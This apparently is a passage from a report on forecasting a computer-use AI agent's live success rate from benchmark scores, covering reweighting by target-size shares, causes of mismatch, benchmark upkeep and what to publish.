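Recalculating the prediction with the live shares and the test accuracies gives 88.4%, so the wrong shares account for 1.8 points of the shortfall. The remaining 1.9 points come from lower accuracy on targets between 24 and 48 pixels. A random sample of 784 live clicks would include only about 78 targets under 16 pixels, and the accuracy measured on them would have a standard error of more than 5 points. The judges should therefore review extra clicks from that bin and weight them down to match the bin's share of live clicks.

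Four causes are worth checking, and more than one may be present:

| Cause | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shares | Accuracy in each bin matches the test, but the live shares differ | Update the share table |
| Different accuracy within bins | The shares match, but accuracy is off in one or two bins | Split those bins, or add test items from the company's own screens |
| Different agent set-up | Accuracy is off in most bins, and the benchmark score also changes when the company reruns it with its own software | Test the agent as the company runs it |
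| Different measure of success | The company's judges and the benchmark's grader disagree about the same finished work | Regrade a sample of benchmark runs by the company's standard |

Changing an agent's set-up can affect its score as much on office work as it did on OSWorld. On *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks based on companies' actual requirements, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 when it ran in Claude Code and 53.5 in Codex.

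A difference in how success is measured can make a benchmark score too high or too low. METR's maintainers were stricter than the automatic tests, but graders also reject good work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues audited failed runs and found that 10.7% had completed the task in a way the grader didn't recognize. If the same were true of an agent that scores 80%, its real success rate would be about 82%. They didn't check runs marked as successes, so the audit can't show whether some of those were wrongly accepted, which could cancel out the difference.

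Causes can also make each other harder to detect. Leest and colleagues tested importance weighting when the mix of customers had changed and a fault had corrupted the data at the same time. Its average error was 0.11, compared with 0.06 for assuming nothing had changed. A company that reweights its score as soon as it sees new shares could likewise make its forecast worse, so it should first check accuracy within the bins.

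### Keeping the forecast current

A forecast can become wrong within months because the software has changed. Five of the 23 failed AssistantBench runs that Dong and colleagues audited involved tasks that were broken by problems such as search engines that no longer worked and pages that required visitors to prove they were human. XLANG Lab addressed more than 300 issues in OSWorld, including changes to websites, when it produced OSWorld-Verified. A company's own test screens also go out of date when a program's buttons move.

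The tasks people give agents also change. In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) argue that a benchmark frozen in one year measures that year's workload. The argument is sound, although they have an interest in making it because their company runs a competing kind of test based on live tasks.

Suppose 90% of an office's requests are easy and 10% are hard, and its agent completes 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, for 90.5% overall. A new agent completes 97% of the easy requests and 70% of the hard ones, so the forecast is 94.3% if the mix stays the same. But staff are impressed by the new agent and send it more hard work, until hard requests make up 35% of the total. The overall success rate is then 87.6%, lower than before the upgrade, even though the new agent is better at both kinds of work. Anyone who watched only the overall rate might switch back to the old agent.

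Publishing the weights creates a different problem, because developers can train to them. In the worked example, improving Model A by 2 points on targets between 24 and 48 pixels would add 0.8 points to its score, while improving it by 10 points on the smallest targets would add only 0.5. A developer who wants a higher score will therefore work on medium-sized buttons. That suits the office in the example, but the model could remain just as likely to miss small icons next to "Delete", where a misclick is dangerous.

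Training on the test items is worse, since the score can then rise without any improvement at work. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, shows how much scores on visible and hidden cases can differ. It gives agents some cases to develop their solutions on and scores them on others. Three of the strongest models scored 48 on the hidden cases but would have scored 64 on the visible ones. The difference was small on several tasks where the hidden cases resembled the visible ones, and larger where the hidden cases tested something new. It therefore seems best to publish the weights, keep most of the items private, and regularly add items from new screens.

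No study has established how often to re-estimate the shares. Every three months seems reasonable for an office whose software and work change gradually. A new agent, a major software update or a new department joining should prompt an immediate re-estimate. Between estimates, the company could judge 100 randomly chosen outcomes a month. Three months of these checks would usually be enough to detect a drop from 90% to 85%, but reliably detecting a drop to 87% would take about eight months.

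The accuracies also need to be measured again for each new version of the agent. Running part of the benchmark may be enough for a first estimate. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) used a method based on item response theory to forecast an agent's pass rate on a set of about 520 tasks. The average error was 2.8 points with 100 tasks and 1.7 points with 200. Errors of this size are small enough to catch a serious decline but too large to detect a 3-point one.

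When the shares change, the company should calculate the new agent's score with both the old and the new table. The score from the old table shows whether the agent has improved on the same mix of work, and the score from the new table forecasts what users will see now.

### What to publish

The score in each bin, along with the number of items, is the most useful thing to publish because readers can then apply their own weights. The share table should come with the number of people and clicks it covers, those people's jobs and software, the dates of the logging, and the number of clicks nobody could classify. Readers also need the agent's version and set-up, the bin boundaries, and the plain score for comparison.

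The uncertainty should cover both the benchmark items and the shares. For Model A, the combined standard error of 1.3 points gives a 95% range of about 87.6% to 92.7%. That range doesn't account for systematic errors in the click logs, so the publisher should also report the forecast under at least one other plausible table. The earlier forecast of 87.0%, for an office with more tiny targets, is outside the range.

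After any live check, the publisher should report the number of outcomes, who judged them and by what standard, and the result for every agent tested. The report should include the forecasts that were wrong, because successes alone don't show how reliable the method is.
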